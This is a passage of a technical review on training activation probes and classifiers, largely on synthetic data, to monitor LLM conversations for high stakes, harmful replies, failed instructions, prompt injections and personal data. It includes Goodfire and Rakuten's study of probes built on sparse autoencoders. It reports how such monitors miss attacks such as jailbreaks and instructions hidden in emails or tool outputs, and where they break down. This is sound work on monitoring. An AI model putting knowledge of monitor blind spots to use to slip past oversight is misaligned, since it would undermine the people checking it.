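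R is a median of separate ratios, so it doesn't equal the second row divided by the first. The whole-mix sizes differ from the earlier medians because this test used only the sets from detailed prompts.

For every concept, each kind of synthetic data alone has a half-gain size of about 7 to 17 examples. The concepts differ much more in how well one kind substitutes for another. On generated samples, the half-gain size for the whole mix is about ten times as large for instructions as for the other concepts, but the size for a single kind is only 1.6 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, poor substitution between kinds accounts for 79% of the gap on generated samples and 66% on real samples.

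A probe trained on real examples of needless refusals did little better than guessing on every other kind of instruction failure. A plausible reason is that a refusal and, for example, an outdated answer have little in common except that neither does what the user asked. High-stakes conversations seem to have more in common, since probes trained on one kind worked well on the others.

The advice to favour breadth therefore matters most for concepts like instruction-following, where a probe could miss much of any kind of failure that its training data leaves out. Leaving out one kind of high-stakes conversation may make very little difference.

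### Estimating the number of examples

Checkervarty turned these results into a planning rule for developers who haven't seen their traffic. The developer lists the K kinds of conversation that the concept covers, generates labelled examples of each, measures T on them, and estimates R:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

With perfect transfer, T is 1 and R is 1. If a probe trained on one kind does no better than chance on the others, T is 0.5 and R equals K. The formula is the straight line between these two points. Multiplying R by the half-gain size for a single kind gives an estimate of the half-gain size for the whole mix.

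For high-stakes conversations, K is 4 and T on generated samples is 0.98. This gives R = 1 + 2·3·0.02 = 1.1, close to the measured 1.2. Multiplying R by the 7 examples for a single kind gives about 8, which matches the measured half-gain size.

For instructions, K is 6 and T is 0.80, so R = 1 + 2·5·0.20 = 3.0, compared with a measured 5.3. Multiplying 3.0 by 11 examples gives an estimated half-gain size of 33, but the measured size was 117. The rule was more accurate with real samples, where T was 0.59. That gives R = 5.1 and an estimate of 87 examples, compared with a measured 75.

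Checkervarty says the estimate of R is good to within a factor of two or three. On real samples, it was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 test sets. On generated samples, it was within a factor of two for 8 of the 13 sets he could measure, and within a factor of three for 10. The largest error was for outdated answers in chats, where the estimate was 3.1 and the measured value was 32.

The rule is thus least reliable on generated samples, the only samples its intended developers have. For all three concepts, transfer was higher between kinds of generated conversation than between kinds of real conversation, perhaps because a generator writes different kinds in a similar style. A developer who measures T on generated text may therefore request too few examples.

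T is more useful for comparing concepts. It ranked them in the right order on both generated and real samples, but it couldn't predict which test sets within a concept would need more data. Checkervarty also tried 118 properties of the test sets and their activations, and none predicted the half-gain size better than knowing the concept.

Checkervarty, an independent researcher working alone, ranked only three concepts, which is a small basis for a general rule. He expects the concepts' relative data needs to carry over to other settings better than the exact numbers. All his test sets are public and contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, unlike live traffic. He reports only AUROC, and a probe whose AUROC stops improving at 80 examples might still need more to catch harmful messages at a 1% false-positive rate.

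He also used some real data to decide when to stop training each probe on synthetic text, checking the probe against separate labelled examples from the same sources as the test sets. Developers without such examples would have to choose the stopping point another way, and their probes might do worse.

### More detailed prompts

The prompt barely affected the half-gain size but could greatly change the level a probe reached. Checkervarty's general prompt defined the concept and gave one example. His detailed prompt added a paragraph describing the kinds of conversation in the test sets and asked for one kind at a time.

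| Concept | AUROC with 590 examples, general prompt | AUROC with 590 examples, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.84–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Instruction followed | 0.67–0.79 | 0.71–0.93 |

The general instruction prompt suggested tasks such as summarising, translating and keeping to a word limit, but it didn't mention stereotyped or outdated answers, so the probe had little chance to learn about them. When Llama generated the data from this prompt, adding more examples made the probe worse, with AUROC falling from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590.

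The detailed prompts probably helped more than they would in practice, because Checkervarty wrote them knowing how the test sets were built, and a developer's description of future traffic will be less accurate. He also tried replacing the long description with short prompts for one test set at a time. The short prompts did about as well on eight of the fourteen sets, but AUROC fell by 0.23 on the set about exaggeration because the short prompt omitted part of what defined the label.

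Writing more examples with the same prompt doesn't fix such omissions. When Checkervarty trained probes only on real samples of the target kind, their fitted levels were 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on generated samples of the same kind levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96, and instructions were lowest. Some of this gap may exist because the real samples share artefacts with the test sets, such as template refusals, which would make the real samples look better than they are.

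Better descriptions can close part of the gap. Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 read samples from six test sets and write five prompts for each set. On one set, the probes differed by 0.23 AUROC, even though all were trained on the same number of examples. These scores show how much the wording of a prompt can matter, but they don't measure how well the method would work on unseen traffic, because Claude had read samples of the test data.

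Other ways of improving the data had mixed results:

- **Adversarial examples:** Language models wrote conversations intended to fool the probe, and Checkervarty retrained it on the successful ones. When the models also received the detailed description, ten rounds raised AUROC by 0.12 for instructions and 0.05 for high-stakes conversations, but by less than 0.01 for harmful replies. None of these probes beat the best one trained on prompted data for its concept.
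- **Several generators:** Combining small sets from all four generators helped high-stakes probes, made little difference for harmful replies, and often did worse than Llama's data alone for instructions.
- **Word filters:** Removing the adversarial examples that were easiest to classify by word counts had no measurable effect, even though stock words can mislead probes.

### Matching generated text to real text

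Developers who have some real messages can use them to guide the generator. *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching* (Ren, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SynAlign, which repeatedly selects real examples unlike those it has already used, has a language model list their features, such as topic and writing style, and generates new text with those features. It then turns every text into a vector and weights the generated examples so that their average vector is close to that of the real ones. This is only a partial match, because two collections with the same average can still differ in variety.

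Ren and colleagues tested SynAlign on text classifiers, not probes. Adding its data to the real training data raised the accuracy of BERT, a small language model, by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points on three public datasets. Most of that gain came from the generated text itself, since the weighting added less than 0.4 points over using all of it. Text that was closer to the real data did not always help more. On two of the datasets, text from a simple prompt was closer than SynAlign's by the paper's distance measure but improved accuracy less.

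SynAlign was also tested for a week on live traffic in the advertising search system of Huawei's app store. A model trained on both real and generated queries earned 2.86% more revenue per thousand impressions than one trained only on real queries. The test measured revenue, and the effect on a safety probe could be different.

*Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead matches synthetic data to real data by its effect on training. The method adjusts synthetic examples until they would change a model's weights in nearly the same way as the real examples, then converts them into readable text. Like SynAlign, it requires real data.

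A developer who has no real messages can still ask a model for varied writing styles. Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* for classifiers that identify what a user wants from a travel assistant. They asked GPT-4.1-mini for messages in styles such as short keywords, blunt commands and slang, and compared the results with messages that varied in topic, such as destination or number of travellers.

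Abbasiantaeb and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B as a classifier on synthetic messages and tested it on real messages from a production trip-planning system. It was 66.0% accurate when the training messages varied in neither topic nor style, 71.5% when topic varied, and 75.1% when style varied. Varying the style helped less on a public dataset, where accuracy rose from 74.8% to 78.1%. They attribute the difference to the wider range of people who write to a production system. With a larger synthetic set, the classifier reached 76.5% on the production messages, compared with 84.3% when they trained it on human-written data.

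They also trained a classifier on synthetic examples for two classes and human-written examples for the rest. The average F1 score for the two synthetic classes fell to 0.38, from 0.84 when every class was synthetic. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise those two classes by the generator's style.

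## Probes compared with classifiers that read only the text

A text-based classifier fine-tuned on synthetic examples can learn the generator's artefacts, just as a probe can. It may learn them more thoroughly, because fine-tuning changes the whole network, while a linear probe fits only a few thousand weights. This is the main reason to expect probes to hold up better than fine-tuned classifiers on real text. A large prompted model isn't trained on the synthetic examples, so it can't learn their artefacts.

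### Why a frozen model might help

The argument for probes comes from image recognition. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared linear probing, which trains only a new final layer on a pretrained network, with fine-tuning, which trains every weight. On ten image datasets, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on images like the training data, compared with 83% for probing. On images from a different source or in a different style, fine-tuning fell to 59% and probing to 66%.

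Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes how the network represents inputs similar to the training data much more than how it represents other inputs. The final layer learns at the same time, so it fits the changed representations and works badly on other inputs.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained network computes a feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and multiplies it by a final weight v. In the training data, x₂ is always 0.

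- **Probing** keeps b₁ and b₂ at 1 and learns v = 2. The output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is correct everywhere.
- **Fine-tuning** starts from v = 0 and adjusts v and b₁ together in tiny steps until v · b₁ = 2, which happens at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. Nothing in the training data depends on b₂, so it stays at 1. The output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

The probe and the fine-tuned network both fit the training data perfectly. For the new input (0, 1), the probe gives the correct answer of 2, while the fine-tuned network gives 1.25.

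Kumar and colleagues found that probing outperforms fine-tuning only if the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Fine-tuning did better when the test images closely resembled the training images, and it could also do better with a weaker pretrained network. They also found that training the final layer alone first, then fine-tuning everything, beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on familiar images and 10 on unfamiliar ones. In the example, fine-tuning would then start with v at 2 and the error already at zero, so it would not change b₁. A developer who prefers a text-based classifier could therefore avoid much of the problem by training it this way.

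However, a probe on a frozen model can still rely on artefacts by giving weight to a feature that reflects the generator's style. Freezing only prevents training from changing the model's features.

### How McKenzie and colleagues set up their comparison

McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with fine-tuned and prompted classifiers on the same six public test sets. The 8,000 synthetic training messages came from pairs of situations with the same topic and kind of user, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In the high-stakes half of one pair about teachers and students, a class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea. In the low-stakes half, a class loses interest in its composting project. GPT-4o wrote the two messages for each pair, with instructions to make them as similar as possible. About 61% of the messages are in English, and the rest are in Hindi, German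 and French.

The pairs still differed in vocabulary. The word-counting classifier that McKenzie and colleagues used to filter out giveaway words labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly. It associated words such as "crisis" and "emergency" with high stakes, and words such as "delightful" and "whiskers" with low stakes.

They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with six pooling rules: last-token, mean, maximum, softmax, attention, and one that takes the highest average score over any run of 40 tokens. They used the attention probe for most comparisons because it did best on the development data, although the softmax probe scored slightly higher on the final test sets.

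The prompted classifiers were Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 1, 12 and 27 billion. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned the four smaller models but not the two largest, because of technical limitations.

McKenzie and colleagues used labelled real data, in the form of development samples from four of the six test collections, to choose the probes' pooling rule and the prompt for each text classifier. The other two, Mental Health and Aya Redteaming, had no development samples, so they are the stricter test.

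### Results on the six test sets

The attention probe's mean AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and 0.916 on the six test sets. The test-set score was higher than that of any 1-billion-parameter classifier, either version of Gemma-3-12B, or prompted Llama-3.1-8B. The three classifiers that did better were fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, prompted Gemma-3-27B and prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for some of the prompted models. Prompted Llama-3.3-70B has a mean AUROC of 0.929 in one part of the appendix and 0.970 in another, so its lead over the probe could be 0.013 or 0.054. For prompted Llama-3.1-8B the figures are 0.877 and 0.916, and the higher one would match the probe. The large prompted models outperform the probe on either set of figures, but the probe's lead over the medium-sized ones is less certain.

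The results for fine-tuning don't clearly support the frozen-model argument. Fine-tuning all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights on synthetic data worked better than training a probe on the frozen model, which scored 0.887. The fine-tuned model even beat the probe on Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B fits the argument better. It roughly matched fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the four collections with development samples but did worse on the other two. McKenzie and colleagues think they may not have found good training settings for Gemma, and the fine-tuned models' results varied considerably between training runs.

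The probe's standing also depended on the test set:

| Test set | Content | Number of test items | Average tokens | Probe compared with text-based classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | Roughly level (AUROC 0.95) |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations with tool use | 734 | 804 | Roughly level |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 | Roughly level |
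| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 86 | 328 | Roughly level |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 | Worse than almost all |
| Aya Redteaming | Multilingual prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 1,513 | 23 | Better than all except prompted Llama-3.3-70B (AUROC 0.90) |

The good result on Aya is hard to interpret because people often disagreed about the correct labels. In a small check, two human labellers agreed with each other on 58% of the Aya prompts and with GPT-4o on 75%. The two highest-scoring classifiers both used Llama-3.3-70B, one through a probe and the other through a prompt. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models differ in what they classify as high-stakes, so Llama-3.3-70B's classifications may simply be closer to GPT-4o's.

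On Mental Health, the probe raised false alarms on short posts with no context, such as "What's the schedule?", and on some longer posts about depression. The synthetic training data did not cover psychological harm. But the fine-tuned classifiers learned from the same data and mostly did better, so the missing topic can't fully explain the probe's poor result.

On ToolACE, the probe missed many high-stakes conversations because the stakes depended on where the assistant was deployed. Looking up a stock price is routine in most settings, but it can be high-stakes when the assistant supplies trading information for a financial company.

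At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text-based classifier detected 55%. The probe's detection rate was low on every dataset except MT Samples. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B also did better than the probe by this measure, though its AUROC was lower in the main comparison.

These are public datasets, balanced and stripped of ambiguous cases, so detection rates on production traffic could be quite different.

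The probe's clearest advantage is that it needs less compute. If the service already runs Llama-3.3-70B to answer the user, the probe adds about a millionth of the compute that a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B would, which is 16 billion operations per token. The saving would disappear if the service had to run a separate model of that size just to supply the probe's activations.

### Probes trained on real data

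Probes can beat prompting when their training data resembles the test data. Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared the two methods at OpenAI, using a version of GPT-4o, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. To detect harassment and violence, they trained probes on 80% of a set of 2,610 passages labelled by experts and tested them on the rest. They also tested probes on the sentiment of film reviews and on whether GPT-4o had answered factual questions correctly.

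For the prompted classifier, GPT-4o was given a yes-or-no question about each passage, and its scores for the two answers were compared. This was a strong baseline when the probes had few training examples, but with enough examples, each of the main kinds of probe could beat it. The probes' lead was largest for detecting wrong factual answers, where GPT-4o had to classify answers it had written itself.

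McKenzie and colleagues say Tillman and Mossing got different results because they trained on real data, tested smaller distribution shifts and put less work into their prompts. Tillman and Mossing agree that their prompted results are probably too low, since they did little prompt engineering and didn't let the model reason before answering. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help, and for harassment and violence it tended to make results worse.

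The first reason fits another result from McKenzie and colleagues. When they added real samples from the test collections to the training data, their probes outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The activations were the same in both cases, so the probes' disadvantage in the main comparison seems to come largely from the synthetic data.

Tillman and Mossing report anecdotally that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. They didn't fine-tune a classifier themselves, and the moderation model was trained on a different, larger dataset, so the comparison isn't controlled. But it suggests that a probe may not be the best use of labelled real data when a developer has plenty of it.

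### Combining a prompt with a probe

A developer can also ask the model a question and then probe its activations instead of reading its answer. Tillman and Mossing call this prompted probing. They place a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the passage and train the probe on the activations at the last token. They suspect the question makes the model gather the relevant information at that token.

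Prompted probes were generally the best option when training examples were scarce. The researchers also tested shifts from English to other languages and from single messages to multi-turn conversations. For the same accuracy on familiar data, prompted probes did at least as well on unfamiliar data as ordinary last-token probes. Combining the probe with the model's own yes-or-no answer did not substantially improve on the better of the two alone. Both apparently relied on much the same information, which is plausible because they came from the same model.

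In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), David and Fomin tested the idea on malicious prompts with three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, holding out each of 13 public datasets in turn. Adding an instruction to classify the request improved detection by up to about 4 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100). The improvement was reliable even when the instruction used meaningless labels. An instruction on an unrelated topic, or one that only asked the model to pay attention, helped little. Asking the model to classify the request therefore seems to matter more than telling it what the classes mean.

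The amount of extra computation depends on how the developer adds the question. Tillman and Mossing rewrote each conversation as plain text first, so the model had to process it again. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, which requires very little extra computation. In both cases the probe still needs training examples and can learn artefacts from them.

### Comparisons from 2026

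*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with a fine-tuned classifier on a different task, telling machine-written text from human-written text. The probes used Llama-3-8B, and the classifier was RoBERTa, a much smaller language model. Both were trained on the same 1,500 texts of one type, such as Reddit posts, and then tested on another type, such as news.

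The results on one benchmark, which covers four domains, look very similar to those of Kumar and colleagues. When the training and test texts came from the same domain, the probe and RoBERTa both had an AUROC of almost exactly 1. When the domains differed, the probe averaged 0.97 and RoBERTa 0.85. Across all four benchmarks, which also varied the language, the generator and the writing task, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.93 and RoBERTa's from 0.92 to 0.84.

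This is the best evidence here for the frozen-model argument on text, but the two models differ greatly in size. Llama-3-8B may have better features to start with, and Quaremba and colleagues didn't fine-tune it for comparison. McKenzie and colleagues compared a probe and a fine-tuned classifier that used the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the classifier performed better.

The same experiments help explain why combining generated positive examples with real negative ones is risky. The probes came close to their best performance with only 10 to 100 examples, so it is very easy to tell from the activations whether a machine wrote a text.

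Fomin compared his Llama-3.1-8B probe for malicious prompts with two ready-made classifiers from Meta, LlamaGuard and PromptGuard 2, and with Llama-3.1-8B prompted as a judge. He trained the probe without the dataset it was tested on and used a threshold of 0.9. The table gives the share of attacks each method caught.

| Type of attack | Probe | LlamaGuard | PromptGuard 2 | Prompted Llama-3.1-8B |
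|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 64.7% | 97.4% | 36.7% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 59.5% | 28.9% | 48.5% | 60.0% |
| Instructions hidden in material such as emails | 53.1% | 27.4% | 37.3% | 7.1% |
| Instructions hidden in an agent's tool outputs | 91.5% | Not applicable | Not applicable | 21.5% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 68.7% | 15.2% | 100.0% | 31.8% |
| False alarms on harmless prompts | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

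LlamaGuard is far better at detecting plain harmful requests, which Meta trained it to recognise. The probe's advantage is greatest for hidden instructions, but it was also trained on other datasets with similar attacks, and Fomin didn't train a text-based classifier on those datasets. The table can help a developer choose between available tools, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from using activations.

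Two other text-based classifiers show how much training data can matter. ProtectAI and Deepset each fine-tuned a version of DeBERTa to detect prompt injections. On Fomin's data, ProtectAI's classifier caught 8% of indirect injections and none of the plain harmful requests, and it wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

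A prompted judge's results can vary just as widely, even without any training. Llama-3.1-8B caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections across four versions of the instruction. The version that caught 93% described the model as a security analyst, and it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. The best usable version caught 46% of the injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68% at the same rate.

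Probes also come close to specialised classifiers at judging replies. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that a non-linear probe with 12.6 million weights on Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 0.83 on BeaverTails, a public dataset for detecting harmful replies. WildGuard and MD-Judge, which have about 7 billion parameters each, scored 0.84 and 0.87, and LlamaGuard 2 scored 0.72. The comparison doesn't measure how a shift from synthetic to real text would affect any of them.

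### Model size, distribution shift and false alarms

The choice between a probe and a text-based classifier depends first on how large a classifier the developer has the compute to run. For a service that runs Llama-3.3-70B, having Llama-3.1-8B also read every conversation would add about 11% to the compute used. Gemma-3-27B would add 39%, and a second pass through Llama-3.3-70B would double it. McKenzie and colleagues found that the two larger models, when only prompted, gave better rankings than the probe. The 8-billion-parameter model did so only after fine-tuning, at least by the figures in their main comparison. A probe on a large model is therefore probably the better choice for a developer who has only enough compute for a small prompted classifier.

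Probes compare less well with text-based classifiers when the deployed model is small. A probe has to use that model's activations, which are less informative than a larger model's, while a text-based classifier can use any model the developer is willing to pay for.

A large shift between the synthetic data and real text favours a large prompted model over a probe, especially if the synthetic data leaves out whole kinds of conversation. The prompted model's accuracy doesn't depend on that data, though it can still misclassify unfamiliar text. Kramár and colleagues, who used Gemini as their prompted classifier, conclude that distribution shift remains difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers. Labelled real examples reduce the shift and can help the probe outperform the prompted model, as they did for Tillman and Mossing. How fine-tuned classifiers rank at different sizes of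 shift is unclear, because the studies have conflicting results and use models of different sizes.

A strict limit on false alarms also favours the better text-based classifiers, as the detection rates of 43% and 55% show. McKenzie and colleagues consider neither the probes nor most of the text-based classifiers good enough to act on users directly. If an alarm only triggers a second check, a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% may be acceptable, and the probe catches many more high-stakes messages at that rate.

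These rates hold only if the developer can set the threshold correctly on real traffic. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. On a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A probe with that error rate would be a poor choice for blocking requests on sensitive topics, even if it ranked ordinary messages well.

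## Personal data in real user messages: the Rakuten study

In 2025, Goodfire and Rakuten took probes trained only on synthetic text and tested them on real messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Probes that used the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) lost less accuracy on these messages than probes that used raw activations. This surprised Goodfire, because most earlier studies had found that SAE features gave no advantage or transferred worse.

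### Labelling every token

Rakuten wanted to remove personal data from messages before its agents sent them to outside language model providers. Removing only the personal data requires knowing exactly where it starts and ends, so the probes label every token as part of a personal name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Because each token gets its own label, the task needs no pooling rule. In "Call Ken on 555-0100", the tokens of "Ken" should be labelled as a name, those of "555-0100" as a phone number, and the rest as none of these.

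The messages are in English and Japanese. In a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Mark Bissell of Goodfire said that the way models split Japanese into tokens had caused many bugs. He also said that the team could evaluate its classifiers on real data.

Goodfire used three test sets, each less like the training data than the one before:

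- **Synthetic:** messages from the same source as the training data.
- **Mixed:** some of those messages, plus synthetic ones that imitate the formatting and class proportions of production traffic.
- **Real:** production messages from Rakuten.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer vector z, in which almost every entry is zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from the few entries that remain. Leaving out the bias terms that many versions add, the formulas are

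z = TopK(W_enc h)

ĥ = W_dec z

Each row of the matrix W_enc produces one entry of z, called a feature. TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². It needs no labels because the correct output is the activation itself. Ideally, each feature will correspond to a concept a person could name, such as phone numbers.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder and decoder use the same directions, and TopK keeps one feature.

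- For h = (3, 4), the three values are 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps the 5, so z = (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly right.
- For h = (3, 3), the values are 3, 3 and 4.2. Now z = (0, 0, 4.2), and the decoder returns (2.52, 3.36). The autoencoder has lost the information that the two numbers were equal.

Goodfire trained its main autoencoder on activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, using English and Japanese web text. Each token's activation has 4,096 numbers and the autoencoder has 32,768 features, an expansion factor of 8. During training, the autoencoder used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token, so some tokens can have more active features than others. When running the trained autoencoder, Goodfire applied BatchTopK across the tokens of one sequence.

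SAE features might help with synthetic training data because they are learned from web text, not from the generator's messages, so a probe that uses only a few of them has less freedom to fit the generator's style. Anthropic reported some encouraging signs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Features learned only from text also responded to images, and a feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of them and to vulnerable code. Anthropic called these observations very preliminary.

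However, an autoencoder can also learn features for punctuation, formatting and style, and a probe may use them if they predict the label. Fomin's classifiers identified a prompt's source dataset more accurately from SAE features than from raw activations, so SAE features don't filter out artefacts.

### The classifiers

Goodfire froze the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and ran the labelled synthetic messages through Llama. It trained some classifiers on the raw activations and others on the SAE features. It did not use the decoder at this stage.

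| Classifier | Input | Method |
|---|---|---|
| SAE probe | SAE features | Random forest |
| Activation probe | Raw activations | XGBoost, with a random forest for comparison |
| Attention probes | Raw activations in one, SAE features in the other | Learned attention weights |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Text | DeBERTa |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether feature 3 is above 0. XGBoost also uses decision trees, but adds them one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, and chose the method that worked best for each input. The SAE probe and the activation probe both use decision trees, so neither is linear.

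All the methods processed test messages in overlapping sections of 128 tokens. Goodfire explains that activations grow larger as the context gets longer, which can make it hard for probes to generalise. Short sections limit this effect.

### Results on synthetic and real messages

Goodfire counted each name, address, phone number or email address as one item. An exact match requires the classifier to predict the item's boundaries exactly. A partial match requires it to label at least half of the item's tokens as personal data of any type.

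Neither partial nor exact matching is an ideal measure for a filter. If a classifier finds four tokens of a six-token address, it scores a partial match, but the filter leaves two tokens in the text. If it finds all six and also flags the next word, it fails the exact match even though the filter removes the whole address.

The SAE probe had higher recall than the activation probe and both attention probes, and a smaller gap between synthetic and real data. The contrast was especially large with the activation probe. Even after extensive tuning, the attention probes transferred worse than the SAE probe, though better than the activation probe. Goodfire shows the recall values only in charts and doesn't state in the text how many more items the SAE probe found.

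SAE features can't fully explain this result. One of the attention probes used them too, and it still did worse than the random forest.

The fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier tied with the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial matches. Every exact match is also a partial match, so DeBERTa must have found more items with imperfect boundaries. In a hypothetical set of 100 addresses, both classifiers might match 80 exactly, while DeBERTa finds at least half of the text in 95 addresses and the SAE probe does so in 90. The SAE probe would then miss more than half of the text in 10 addresses, compared with 5 for DeBERTa. Rakuten's main concern was missed personal data, so DeBERTa was the better choice by this measure.

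Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the right choice in some settings, but argues that with probes, a company can add a detector for another kind of data without retraining or risking the existing ones. It also argues that people can inspect SAE features to check whether a probe relies on spurious cues. It describes the features its probe used as very interpretable, but gives no results.

The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another text-based option, a free model available since April 2026. It detects eight kinds of private information, including the four that Rakuten needed. It has 1.5 billion weights but uses only 50 million of them at a time. It chooses a consistent sequence of labels for the whole text rather than labelling each token separately, which should reduce boundary errors. OpenAI trained it on public and synthetic text, and warns that it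 may do worse on languages other than English, non-Latin scripts and unfamiliar kinds of names. Rakuten would therefore need to test it on Japanese messages.

### Cost and prompted models

Goodfire also compared its best probe with prompted language models. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 performed about as well as the probe but cost about 10 and 500 times as much, respectively. Goodfire gives the range as 15 to 500 times in a customer story on its website, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, and doesn't explain the difference.

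These savings come from using a small model, not from the autoencoder. Goodfire notes that raw-activation probes save money for the same reason. DeBERTa would probably cost even less because it is smaller than Llama.

When Goodfire prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data itself, its F1 score was 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe on the same model. Llama's activations therefore held information that it didn't report when prompted. Goodfire doesn't say which test set these scores come from, or whether they count exact or partial matches. If the test messages were synthetic, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on similar ones. The 51% also depends on how good the prompt was.

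### Goodfire's commercial interest

Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, and wrote the study with its customer, Rakuten. It used the project to promote Ember, its interpretability platform. At the time of the Latent Space interview, Goodfire had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Outsiders can't check the result on real data because Rakuten's messages are private.

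Goodfire advertises the Rakuten system as having "best-in-class recall", but in the study DeBERTa had equal recall on exact matches and higher recall on partial ones.

However, Goodfire published those DeBERTa results itself, and it has less reason to favour SAE probes over raw-activation probes, since it offers both. In the Latent Space interview, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said that raw-activation probes had beaten SAE probes in many of its other projects, including ones on hallucinations and harmful intent, and that much of its research concerns what might come after SAEs. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announcing that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API.

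### Results by language and with wrong labels

On test data like the training data, the SAE probes beat the activation probes when the messages were only in Japanese or in both languages, but not when they were only in English. Goodfire doesn't report a similar comparison for real messages.

The Japanese result isn't directly comparable with the others, because Goodfire used the Instruct version of Llama instead of the base version, a slightly different type of autoencoder, and an expansion factor of 32. The difference between Japanese and English may therefore be partly due to the autoencoder or the model.

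Goodfire also tested how mistakes in the training labels affected the probes. It corrupted between 1% and 50% of the training data by giving randomly chosen personal-data tokens the label of another type, such as labelling part of a phone number as an email address. The SAE probes generally did better than the activation probes across these levels, even on English-only data.

These mistakes are less harmful than they sound because all the personal data still had some label, so the training data still showed which tokens to remove. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other three types, the correct label was still the most common at 50% corruption, and each wrong one made up about 17%. The experiment didn't test what happens when a labeler misses a name, which would be a more serious error for a filter.

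### Earlier evidence on SAE features

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison, testing SAE probes against five standard methods on raw activations, including logistic regression and XGBoost, across 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, first with SAE probes among the options and then without them. This measures whether SAE probes are a useful addition to the methods a developer already has.

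With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't improve average performance when training data was scarce or one class was rare. To test the effect of wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues reversed up to half of the training labels and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They found no meaningful advantage for the SAE probe at any proportion of reversed labels.

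They also tested eight distribution shifts, such as translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on raw activations generally did better than SAE probes. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A feature that is easy to interpret can therefore still be too narrow to work on new text.

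Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got similar results in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets and jailbreaks. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. SAE probes with around 20 features were almost perfect on data similar to their training data but clearly worse on the new data. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

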